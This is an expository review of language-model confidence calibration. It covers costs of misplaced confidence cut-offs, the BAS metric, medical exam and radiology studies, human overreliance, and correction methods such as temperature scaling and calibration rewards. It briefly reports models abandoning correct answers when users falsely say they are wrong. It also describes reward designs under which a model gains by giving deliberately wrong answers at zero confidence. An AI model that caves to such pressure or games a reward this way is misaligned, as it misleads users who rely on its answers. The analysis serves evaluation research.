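A system built on a language model can act on some answers automatically and pass the rest to a person. The designer can sort answers by the model's confidence, setting a cut-off such as 90% and having a person check everything below it. A wrong answer below the cut-off then takes up a few minutes of someone's time, but the system acts on a wrong answer above it without any check. If the designer chose the cut-off using multiple-choice questions and users then ask questions without options, the same cut-off can let through many more errors.

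### What a misplaced cut-off costs

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses a model to answer questions from staff about doses. An immediate right answer is worth 1 unit, a wrong one costs 9, and passing the question to a pharmacist counts as 0. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, acting on it is worth on average

$$p - 9(1 - p) = 10p - 9,$$

which is positive only when $p$ is above 0.9.

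The pharmacy tests the model on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. The model's confidence is above 90% on 600 of them, and 95% of those answers are right. Acting on those answers gains an average of 0.5 each, or 300 in total, so the pharmacy sets its cut-off at 90%. Staff then type in 1,000 questions of their own, without answer options. The model's confidence is again above 90% on 600 of them, but only 65% of those answers are right. Acting on these answers loses an average of 2.5 each, or 1,500 in total, and the number of wrong answers that go out rises from 30 to 210.

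The pharmacy would not notice the change in its daily work, because the pharmacist still receives 400 of every 1,000 questions. It would find the extra errors only by checking a sample of the answers above the cut-off, which the system was supposed to save it from checking.

A higher confidence cut-off would help only if accuracy kept rising with confidence. If the free-text answers are 65% right at every confidence level above 90%, no cut-off in that range makes acting on them worthwhile, and the pharmacist should see all of these answers.

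The harm also depends on how serious an error is. If a wrong answer loses $L$ times what a right one gains, acting is worthwhile on average when $p$ is above $L/(1 + L)$. In a quiz app where a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, the break-even point is 50%. Answers that are right 65% of the time would still gain an average of 0.3 each, so the same calibration error would do little harm.

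### Why ECE can miss the problem

Expected calibration error (ECE) averages over all of a model's answers, but the losses come only from answers above the confidence cut-off. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions, and a pharmacy acts on the 100 answers from each model that have 95% confidence.

| Model | 100 answers at 95% confidence | 900 answers at 60% confidence | ECE | Value of acting on the 100 |
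|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% right | 60% right | 0.03 | −250 |
| B | 95% right | 63.3% right | 0.03 | +50 |

An ECE of 0.03 is slightly better than GPT-4o's 0.037 on SimpleQA with options. But all of model A's calibration error is in the answers that the pharmacy acts on, while model B's is in answers that the pharmacist checks anyway. Model A's 30-point gap between confidence and accuracy adds only 0.03 to the average because it affects a tenth of the answers.

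ECE also counts overconfidence and underconfidence equally, although one can do much more harm than the other. For example, a model's confidence can be off by 30 points in either direction. If it gives 65% confidence to answers that are 95% right, the pharmacist checks them unnecessarily, and the pharmacy misses an average gain of 0.5 per answer. If it gives 95% confidence to answers that are 65% right, the pharmacy loses an average of 2.5 per answer.

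A pharmacy that knows its costs can measure accuracy above its own confidence cut-off, but researchers who publish a benchmark for many kinds of users can't, because each user has a different cut-off.

### A score that charges for confident errors

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by averaging over all possible thresholds. Its Behavioral Alignment Score assumes a range of users, each with a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, who accept an answer when the model's confidence $s$ in it is at least $t$. A user gains 1 by accepting a right answer, loses $t/(1-t)$ by accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 by declining to use the answer. At a threshold of 0.9 the loss is 9, as in the pharmacy example.

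With thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, a right answer earns 1 from a share $s$ of the users. A wrong answer costs each of those users $t/(1-t)$, and adding up these costs gives $-s - \ln(1-s)$. The score for one answer is therefore

$$U = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right,} \\ s + \ln(1 - s) & \text{if it is wrong.} \end{cases}$$

BAS is the average of $U$ over all answers. A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%, while a right answer scores at most 1. Declining every answer scores 0, so a negative BAS means that users who followed the model's confidence would do worse on average than users who ignored the model.

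A model can't improve its expected score by exaggerating or hedging. If its answer has probability $p$ of being right and it states confidence $s$, its expected score is $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$. The slope with respect to $s$ is $1 - (1-p)/(1-s)$, which is 0 only at $s = p$.

Wu and colleagues give an example with four answers, the first two right and the last two wrong. One model's confidences are 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, and another's are 0.9, 0.9, 0.99 and 0.01. If each distinct confidence has its own bin, both models have an ECE of 0.30. But the first model has a BAS of 0.32 and the second has −0.45, almost entirely because of the second model's wrong answer at 0.99 confidence.

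BAS still can't replace a calculation with the user's own costs. It correctly ranks model B (0.32) above model A (0.20) from the table above, but model A's score is positive even though the pharmacy would lose money on it. This happens because half of the imagined users have thresholds below 0.5 and lose less from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one. Wu and colleagues also define weighted versions for users who need more certainty. With a weight of $3t^2$, which emphasizes high thresholds, model A scores −0.03 and model B scores 0.12.

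A wrong answer at exactly 100% confidence would make the BAS negative infinity, so Wu and colleagues treat 100% as 99.99%. Such an error scores −8.2, but would score −12.8 if they had used 99.9999%. For models that often claim to be certain, the size of a negative BAS therefore depends partly on this choice.

### Twelve models on two benchmarks

Wu and colleagues compared the stated confidence of twelve models on MedQA (multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam) and on SimpleQA, without options. The questions differ, so this isn't a paired test of format. It does show how badly a good result on one benchmark can mislead someone who will use the model for something else. These are the results for six of the models:

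| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA ECE | MedQA BAS | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA BAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.1% | 0.026 | 0.76 | 29.9% | 0.527 | −0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 91.3% | 0.035 | 0.70 | 21.4% | 0.705 | −1.30 |
| gpt-oss | 91.0% | 0.026 | 0.74 | 12.0% | 0.585 | −0.66 |
| Mistral Medium | 84.8% | 0.064 | 0.57 | 20.2% | 0.688 | −1.26 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 84.0% | 0.036 | 0.57 | 19.4% | 0.681 | −2.97 |
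| GPT-4o-mini | 79.8% | 0.106 | 0.48 | 8.9% | 0.842 | −3.86 |

All twelve models had a positive BAS on MedQA and a negative one on SimpleQA. Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same accuracy and ECE on SimpleQA, but Llama's BAS was much worse because more of its wrong answers had confidence close to 100%.

Moving the confidence cut-off would hardly have helped GPT-4o on SimpleQA. Wu and colleagues also report the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average error rate as a user accepts more and more answers, starting with the most confident. Accepting GPT-4o's answers in random order would give about 0.79, its overall error rate, while accepting them in order of confidence gave 0.76. On MedQA, ordering by confidence lowered the average error rate substantially, from 0.09 to 0.05.

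Models can have a positive BAS even when they write an answer instead of choosing one. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems with numerical answers, five of the twelve models did. Those five solved 55% to 85% of the problems, while the other seven solved 43% or fewer. GPT-4o solved 12% and had a BAS of −5.06. This fits the earlier evidence that stated confidence fails mainly on questions that are hard for the model.

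Wu and colleagues also asked five models to list three candidate answers to each SimpleQA question, with a probability for each. This raised every model's BAS, and Llama 3.3's rose from −2.97 to −0.25. No score rose above 0, so the models' confidence was less harmful but still not worth following.

The problem extends beyond questions with short answers. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) applies BAS to agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. Stated confidence and confidence based on repeated samples both had large negative scores, because both were close to the maximum on failed attempts.

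### Medical exams with answer options

Much of the evidence on confident errors in medicine comes from multiple-choice exams. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 2,522 MedQA questions. For each model, they found the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, first using stated confidence and then using the probability of the answer letter. The table shows results for four of the nine models.

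| Model | Right above cut-off, stated confidence | Wrong answers that passed, stated confidence | Right above cut-off, answer probability | Wrong answers that passed, answer probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 26% | 98% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 51% | 94% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 82% | 72% | 96% | 10% |
| GPT-3.5 | 61% | 91% | 73% | 37% |

Given the pharmacy's costs, a cut-off works only if more than 90% of the answers above it are right. Only GPT-4o, of the nine models, met this condition when the cut-off used stated confidence. When it used answer probability, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 (70B) met it too. GPT-3.5 gave near-certain confidence scores so often that a 98% cut-off let through 91% of its wrong answers.

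These results are probably optimistic because Bentegeac and colleagues chose each cut-off on the same questions they used to test it. Their method also gives equal weight to catching wrong answers and keeping right ones. Someone who loses nine times as much from accepting a wrong answer as from rejecting a right one would choose a stricter cut-off, if the model's confidence scores allowed one.

A confidence cut-off that works on one set of questions can also fail on another. When GPT-4o stated more than 92% confidence on MedQA, 95% of its answers were right. On SimpleQA in Wu and colleagues' test, 79% of its answers were wrong, although its average confidence could have been as high as 92% (its accuracy of 0.214 plus its ECE of 0.705). This comparison is rough because the two studies used different prompts.

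Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested twelve models on 655 multiple-choice licensing questions in five specialties, each in its original wording and two paraphrases, for a total of 1,965 items. The models' average confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. Four of the twelve were slightly more confident when wrong. In the published summary, GPT-4o has the largest increase in confidence when right, at 5.4 points, but in the detailed results Llama 3 (70B) has an increase of 5.9. Even a 5.9-point gap is far too small for a confidence cut-off to separate right answers from wrong ones reliably.

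Confidence also differed between models in ways unrelated to their accuracy. GPT-4o was right 74% of the time with an average confidence of 63%, while GPT-3.5 was right 49% of the time with an average confidence of 82%. If a hospital accepted answers from either model at 80% confidence or above and sent the rest to a person, it would accept GPT-3.5's average wrong answer (83% confidence) and send GPT-4o's average right answer (64% confidence) to a person. Each model therefore needs its own cut-off, which has to be reset when the model changes.

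In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination*, Xu, Cong and colleagues (2025) gave four systems 237 multiple-choice questions and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The systems rated nearly all their answers 8 or higher, including 97% to 99.5% of each system's right answers and 88% to 94% of its wrong ones. Rejecting answers rated below 8 would have stopped only 18 of the 224 errors.

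Of the 28 answers rated below 8, 18 were wrong, a much higher share than among all 948 answers. But the other 206 errors had no low rating to warn users. All four systems were less than 90% right on their high-confidence answers, so at the pharmacy's costs each would have caused a loss.

A user might try to make up for this by challenging an answer. When the researchers told the systems that their answer was incorrect, whether or not it was, about a third of the answers changed. After three such challenges, GPT-4o had replaced 41 right answers with wrong ones and corrected 18 wrong ones. Gemini 2.0 Pro had replaced 43 right answers with wrong ones and corrected 10. The systems often abandoned their answers under this mild pressure, even though they rated nearly all of them 8 or higher.

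Newer models do better. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, 100 from each of 20 specialties.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, averaged over specialties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
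| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but had a considerably higher calibration error, which Boie and colleagues attribute to overconfidence. Average expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 on skin diseases to 0.141 on social and preventive medicine. Some of that range is due to chance, since each model answered only 100 questions per specialty, but the models were systematically overconfident in preventive medicine. A confidence cut-off chosen on questions pooled from all specialties would therefore be riskier there.

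Confident errors have to be counted directly, because ECE doesn't measure how common they are. Boie and colleagues interpret an ECE of 0.10 as at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten decisions, but a model that always states 60% confidence and is right half of the time also has an ECE of 0.10 and makes no high-confidence errors. Model A in the earlier example has an ECE of only 0.03, but 35% of its high-confidence answers are wrong.

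Several of these failures happened when the model was shown the answer options. A multiple-choice format often makes calibration look better, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, even on the test questions themselves.

### Free-text answers to patients

In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) studied free-text answers to questions a patient might ask about a radiology report. They generated 2,000 questions from 200 real reports. Three models answered each question twice, once with details such as the patient's age and insurance and once without, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded the 12,000 answers. Radiologists reviewed 1,200 of them, and Gemini's grades matched their final judgment on 90.5%.

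Grok gave fully accurate answers 94.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 93.8% and GPT-4o mini 83.9%. Of the 12,000 answers, 146 contained clinically significant errors (this is the sum of the three models' counts; the study's summary gives 131). Of these errors, 129 (88%) had a confidence of at least 8. In one, a model told an 87-year-old trauma patient about a rib fracture that the report didn't mention.

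As with the nursing exam, the 88% has to be compared with the ratings of the other answers. About 16% of GPT-4o mini's high-confidence answers were inadequate, almost the same as its overall error rate, so its confidence was useless as a filter. Claude's confidence was somewhat more useful. Claude rated roughly 97% of all its answers at 8 or more, but only 16 of its 26 clinically significant errors. That hints at some ability to recognize its worst mistakes, although 26 errors are too few to rely on.

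Unlike SimpleQA's questions, these came with the report in the prompt, so the models mostly had to interpret information instead of recalling it. Accuracy was therefore much higher and confident errors much rarer. But a patient who reads an answer at home may have no radiologist to catch an error, and one error about a fracture or a blood clot can do far more harm than nine right answers do good.

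Estimating a model's confidence from repeated answers has also failed in medicine. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used this method because earlier medical research had found that it outperformed other ways of estimating uncertainty. The study's best models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were still overconfident despite low accuracy, and smaller models were even more overconfident.

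### How people respond to a confident answer

When no automatic cut-off filters the model's answers, the user has to decide whether to trust an answer, look it up or ask someone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), measured how well people make this judgment. Participants saw a model's answer with its standard explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be correct.

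People's estimates of the models' accuracy had a much higher ECE than the models' own confidence, for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the models' accuracy. Good calibration inside a model therefore isn't enough to protect users, because the model may assign an answer a suitably low probability while its explanation convinces the reader.

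People can also avoid errors by declining to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether access to AI advice changes people's willingness to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could also get an answer from a language model. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

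| Experiment | How the AI advice appeared | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Declined with money at stake, without AI | Declined with money at stake, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, from a live model | 36% | 6% | No test | No test |
| 1b | On request, from prepared wrong answers | 44% | 3% | No test | No test |
| 2 | On request | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
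| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

The researchers chose questions that the model almost always answered wrongly, so the experiments show what happens when a plausible answer is wrong and the person has little way of knowing. They don't show that AI advice makes people less accurate in general. Several stronger models could answer most of the questions, although all three that the researchers checked failed on the hardest. When advice is usually right, it is sensible to follow it and decline less often.

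Experiment 2 also measured confidence. When participants had access to AI and no money was at stake, their average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100, while their share of right answers fell from 28% to 10%. The press article *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) combines results from different experiments. It puts this rise in confidence beside a drop in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, which comes from experiment 1b. In experiment 2, the drop was from 17% to 1%.

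Money made people more careful but didn't eliminate the effect. Because a right answer earned as much as a wrong answer lost, answering paid off on average only if a participant was more than 50% likely to be right. In experiment 2, participants with AI advice and money at stake were right 17% of the time, yet declined to answer only 2% of the questions. They asked for advice less often when money was at stake (4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4), which may explain why their accuracy improved from 10% to 17%.

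Automatic advice in experiment 4 had the same effect as advice that people had to request. This matters because search engines and writing tools now show unrequested AI answers. An "I don't know" also leads a person to consult someone else, so wrong advice can remove the human check that a cut-off is supposed to trigger.

Marcoccia and colleagues compared advice with no advice, though, and didn't vary how certain the advice sounded. Some of the effect may come from just having an answer. Their results show that people often fail to filter out wrong answers, but not how much stating lower confidence would help.

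### When users don't see a number

One could object that calibration scores have little to do with these harms, because most chatbot users never see a confidence percentage and so can't be misled by a wrong one. The models in many of these studies stated their confidence only because researchers asked for it.

This is true of the number itself, but the objection doesn't apply to systems like the pharmacy's, where software reads the number and the user sees only the result. Staff there would reasonably assume that any answer they receive has passed a check.

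In ordinary chats, people have to judge certainty from other signs, such as tone, fluency and detail. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues overestimated the models' accuracy after reading only standard explanations. Specialists may be vulnerable too. In the radiology study, experts had explicit instructions to put safety and accuracy above fluency, but they initially overlooked a serious omission in an answer about a trauma report. Shin and colleagues blame the answer's professional tone, though this is their interpretation of one case, since they didn't vary the tone.

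Boie and colleagues cite earlier evidence that users are less likely to overrely on a model when it expresses uncertainty. A developer could therefore replace the missing percentage with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". This would help only if the model hedged more often when it was wrong. Omar and colleagues found an average difference of less than two points between confidence in right and wrong answers, so a model that chose its wording based on its confidence would hedge on both almost equally. Users would then either distrust good answers or learn to ignore the hedges.

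Free text probably makes the problem worse for a reader, though none of these studies tested that directly. A list of options shows that other answers exist, but a chatbot normally gives one answer in fluent prose, so the reader has to think of the alternatives.

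## Whether corrections carry over from one format to the other

A correction for a model's overconfidence may not carry over from multiple-choice questions to free text. Developers have a reason to fit it on multiple-choice answers, which are much easier to grade, but even a smaller change than removing the options can make a correction fail. Kim and Kang's correction, fitted under one free-text prompt, did worse under another than assigning 50% confidence to every answer.

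### Why a temperature for letters doesn't fit sentences

Temperature scaling is the standard correction for answer probabilities. Before a model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible token. Temperature scaling divides every logit $z_i$ by the same number $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The developer tries different values of $T$ on a set of graded questions and keeps the one with the lowest average $-\log p$ for the right answers. $T$ is the only number to fit. A value above 1 reduces overconfidence without changing the model's choice of letter.

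The denominator in temperature scaling is a sum over the possible answers. It has four terms for four lettered options, but for free text it would need a term for every sentence the model could write. A developer could apply the temperature to each token instead, but the effects would multiply across the sentence. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95 and a single alternative at 0.05. A temperature of 2.5, which largely repaired the letter probabilities of Kadavath and colleagues' post-trained models, lowers each token's probability to 0.76. That would be a moderate correction for a single letter, but it cuts the probability of the whole sentence from 0.60 to 0.07.

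Listing every sentence wouldn't solve the problem either, because the temperature would treat different wordings of one answer as separate answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.55 in a single wording and a wrong answer 0.45, split evenly among three wordings. At a temperature of 2, the right answer drops to 0.39 and the wrong one rises to 0.61. The correction has changed which answer is more probable, which can't happen when each answer is a single letter.

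A developer could group sampled answers by meaning and fit a temperature to each group's share of the samples. But that would be a new correction, and fitting it would require graded free-text answers.

Liu, Khalifa and Wang (2023), in *LITCAB*, point out another limit. Temperature scaling doesn't reorder a model's candidate answers, so it is little help to someone who wants to filter out the wrong ones. They add a small trained layer that reads the model's internal state at each token and adjusts the logits. It increases the number of parameters by less than 2%. The training compares a right answer with wrong ones sampled from the model and minimizes

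$$\max\bigl(0,\; 1 + \hat{p}(\text{wrong}) - \hat{p}(\text{right})\bigr),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the length-normalized answer probability.

Liu and colleagues' method reduced Llama 2 (7B)'s average ECE by as much as 30% on eight free-text tasks. But its loss reaches zero only when the right answer scores 1 and the wrong one 0, so it trains the model to separate right answers from wrong ones and doesn't directly train it to give a score of 0.7 to answers that are right 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues collected separate training examples for each task, so their results aren't evidence of transfer.

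### Turning a free-text answer into a yes-or-no question

Temperature scaling can work for free-text answers if the model judges its answer with a single token. In *Thermometer*, Shen, Das and colleagues (2024) show the model its own answer and ask whether it is correct, much like P(True). They then adjust the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as they would those of multiple-choice letters.

Thermometer is a small network that predicts the temperature to use for a new set of questions without needing graded answers to them. It estimates a temperature from the language model's internal representation of each question, then averages the estimates over the set. It learns to do this from graded questions on other tasks.

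Shen and colleagues tested it with LLaMA-2-Chat (7B) on MMLU, which has lettered options, and on MRQA, a collection of question-answering datasets with free-text answers. The table gives the average ECE.

| Correction | MMLU, letters | MRQA, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.127 |
| One temperature fitted on other datasets | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| Thermometer | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Temperature fitted on the test's own graded answers | 0.062 | 0.029 |

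Thermometer recovered most of the possible improvement on MMLU, but on MRQA its advantage over a single borrowed temperature was smaller than the uncertainty in the results.

The MRQA column measures confidence in the verdict, not in the answer. If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.9, that counts as 90% confidence, and the verdict is correct if the answer was wrong. Because the model chooses between only two tokens, adjusting the temperature moves all the scores toward or away from 0.5 without changing their order. This can make the scores more accurate, but it can't improve AUROC within a dataset, so it doesn't help a user decide which answers to check first.

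A Thermometer trained on BIG-bench also worked on MMLU, and one trained on MMLU worked on BIG-bench, but both benchmarks are multiple-choice. For free text, Shen and colleagues trained a new Thermometer on free-text answers. They didn't test whether one trained on either format works on the other. The yes-or-no question would make that test easy, since a developer could train on the model's verdicts about chosen options and then apply the result to its verdicts about written answers.

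### Training a judge on graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, tested transfer between formats. They made an open-ended version of MMLU by removing the options and having the model write an answer, which GPT-3.5 Turbo graded against the correct option. They could then train on one format and test on the other with the same kind of question.

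They used three models (LLaMA-2 7B and 13B, and Mistral 7B) and the instruction-tuned version of each. Every model answered about 20,000 questions from 16 other datasets and learned to predict which of its answers were correct. Kapoor and colleagues compared three ways of learning this:

- **Probe:** a small network reads the model's final internal state, and the model itself doesn't change.
- **LoRA:** training also adjusts the model through low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added parameters.
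- **LoRA + Prompt:** the adapted model answers a multiple-choice question about whether the proposed answer is correct.

The training also penalized the adapted model for moving away from its original predictions. Without this penalty, average ECE was 0.299 instead of 0.108, although AUROC was nearly the same (0.702 and 0.716).

Before any training, the probability of the chosen letter predicted correctness fairly well, and better in stronger models, while the length-normalized probability of a written answer generally didn't, even in stronger models. In free text, sampled confidence could be well calibrated but separated right answers from wrong ones poorly. Stated confidence separated them better but was poorly calibrated, even after temperature scaling.

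Training improved ECE and AUROC in both formats. The probe alone beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but good results on free-text answers required adapting the model. Training on about 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000.

LoRA + Prompt did almost as well when the training and test formats differed as when they matched. Transfer from multiple choice to free text was harder than the reverse. The probe did not transfer in that direction, but LoRA + Prompt trained only on multiple-choice answers did better on free text than a probe trained on free text. A likely reason for the asymmetry is that a judge trained with options can learn to compare the answer with the alternatives in the prompt, which free-text prompts don't have.

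This is good evidence that a learned ability to judge correctness can carry over to questions without answer options. The AUROC results are cleaner evidence than the ECE results, because Kapoor and colleagues calculated ECE after fitting a temperature on held-out answers. This can lower ECE but can't change the order of scores from a yes-or-no judge.

The free-text results also depend on the grader. On five MMLU subjects, accuracy as graded by GPT-3.5 Turbo differed from accuracy as graded by people by 8.7 percentage points on average, and by 14.8 on anatomy and mathematics. A judge trained on such grades learns to predict them, including the grader's mistakes. If the same grader then scores the test, those mistakes don't show up as calibration error.

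A correction can go wrong on a kind of task missing from its training data, as a test on 62 easy programming problems shows. The table compares the results of LoRA + Prompt with those from asking the same yes-or-no question before training.

| Model | Problems solved | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 (7B) | 3.2% | 0.410 | 0.464 | 0.569 | 0.800 |
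| Mistral (7B) | 27.4% | 0.702 | 0.214 | 0.662 | 0.851 |
| Mistral (7B), instruction-tuned | 21.0% | 0.527 | 0.561 | 0.471 | 0.702 |

AUROC rose for all three models, but ECE got worse for two of them. LLaMA-2's AUROC is very uncertain because it solved only two of the 62 problems. Training taught the judges something about which programs were likely to work, but not how often programs work in general. A developer would still need some graded answers from the new task to correct the scale of the judge's confidence scores, though far fewer than it takes to train a judge.

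The judges partly learn which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. To measure this, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the model's answers in the training data with wrong options but kept the original grades. A judge trained on this data could learn only from the questions. It did about as well as a probe, but much worse than a judge trained on the real answers. Judges also worked on other models' answers, and Mistral 7B judged LLaMA-2 7B's answers better than LLaMA-2 did.

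Later work adds evidence that corrections carry over from free text to multiple choice, the easier direction. Seo and colleagues trained ADVICE only on free-text answers from TriviaQA, yet it also improved the calibration of stated confidence on multiple-choice questions. After training, ECE was more than twice as high on LogiQA as on MMLU, which was easier for both models. Harder questions may therefore hinder transfer more than a new format does. *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-tuning* instead trains for free text from the start, using a loss function based on decision theory that accounts for the model's uncertainty.

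### Changing the model's own probabilities

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, try to avoid fitting a new temperature for every dataset. Their method, CALM, changes the model during fine-tuning and has two levels. The lower level trains the model on correct answers as usual, but gives each token in the vocabulary its own adjustable temperature and offset. The upper level sets these temperatures and offsets to spread the model's probabilities as widely as possible on held-out questions. Each level constrains the other, because unlimited spreading would make the model underconfident and less accurate.

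The upper level needs no graded answers, but the full procedure still depends on them because Jin and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the lowest ECE.

The study tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks. The "other data" in the table is Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses.

| Model | ECE, no correction | Temperature, other data | Temperature, matching data | CALM, other data | CALM, matching data |
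|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 | 0.105 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.088 | 0.086 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 | 0.082 | 0.253 |

Temperature scaling worked very well for three of the four models when it was fitted on matching data, but was unreliable otherwise. For Llama and Vicuna, a temperature fitted on other data was worse than no correction. When trained on other data, CALM improved calibration for all four models, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. CALM did far worse on Llama and Mistral when trained on matching questions than when trained on other data, which is hard to explain if it works by learning when each model is likely to be wrong. Results for these two models varied more between runs than results for the others, so their exact figures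 are less reliable.

Alpaca's responses are mostly free text, so this experiment changes both the subject and the format. Its results can't show how much each change made the temperatures fitted on other data less effective.

For free text, Jin and colleagues trained on PopQA and tested on TriviaQA, using sampled confidence. Mean Sem-ECE, the calibration error of that confidence, was 0.0671 with CALM and 0.0846 for the uncorrected models. Almost all the gain came from two models. Mistral's error fell from 0.074 to 0.037 and Vicuna's from 0.142 to 0.111, while Llama's and OLMo's barely changed. Because the models wrote free-text answers in both training and testing, the result shows some transfer to new questions but doesn't test transfer between formats.

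### Rewarding honest confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a model loses nothing by guessing with full confidence. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a Brier score to the reward and call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model reasons, answers and states a confidence $q$. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

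$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2.$$

If a model has probability $p$ of being right and states confidence $q$, the slope of its average reward with respect to $q$ is $2(p - q)$, so the reward is highest at $q = p$. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.49 for stating 70%, 0.45 for stating 50% and 0.40 for stating 100%. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the highest average reward. Leng and colleagues' adjusted reward is not proper.

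At $q = p$, the expected reward is $p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Not every proper rule has this property. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, can lead a model to write wrong answers with almost no confidence. For example, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0. Under RLCR, the honest answer would earn 0.25 on average.

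Even with an upper limit, a penalty can encourage wrong answers if its weight is too large. If RLCR counted the Brier score twice, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would receive an average reward of 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, and the model would again do better by being wrong on purpose.

Damani and colleagues report that RLCR substantially improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy, both on the kinds of task used in training and on unfamiliar ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. RLCR also beat separate classifiers trained to score the finished answers.

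The reward formula does not depend on answer options, so a developer can apply it directly to free-text answers and avoid the transfer problem if a program or another model can grade them reliably. Better average calibration on unfamiliar tasks does not show whether confidence learned from choosing options would stay calibrated for written answers. Testing this would require training a model with RLCR on only one format, then testing it on the same questions in both.

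### Penalizing wrong answers more than abstentions

Most benchmarks give 0 both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that admits uncertainty. To change this, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, the same penalty that BAS uses. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above $t$. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points.

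This would change the incentives more in multiple choice than in free text. Under ordinary scoring, a blind guess earns 0.25 points on average with four options and almost nothing in free text, so multiple-choice tests reward guessing more. At a target of 75%, the same guess among four options would lose 2 points on average.

The penalty gives a model a reason to abstain but doesn't help it recognize its wrong answers. Suppose a model has about 80% confidence in every answer and is right 35% of the time, much like GPT-4o on SimpleQA without options. At a target of 75%, it would answer every question and score −1.6 per question. At a target of 90%, it would always abstain. The proposal can therefore expose poor calibration, but fixing it requires training. A single target also tests confidence at only one point, so at a target of 75% a model gets the same score whether it is 76% or 99% sure.

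The choice of target also affects which model ranks higher. Suppose model X answers every question and gets 80% right, while model Y answers 60% of the questions and gets 95% of those right.

| Target | Cost of a wrong answer | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.00 | 0.30 |

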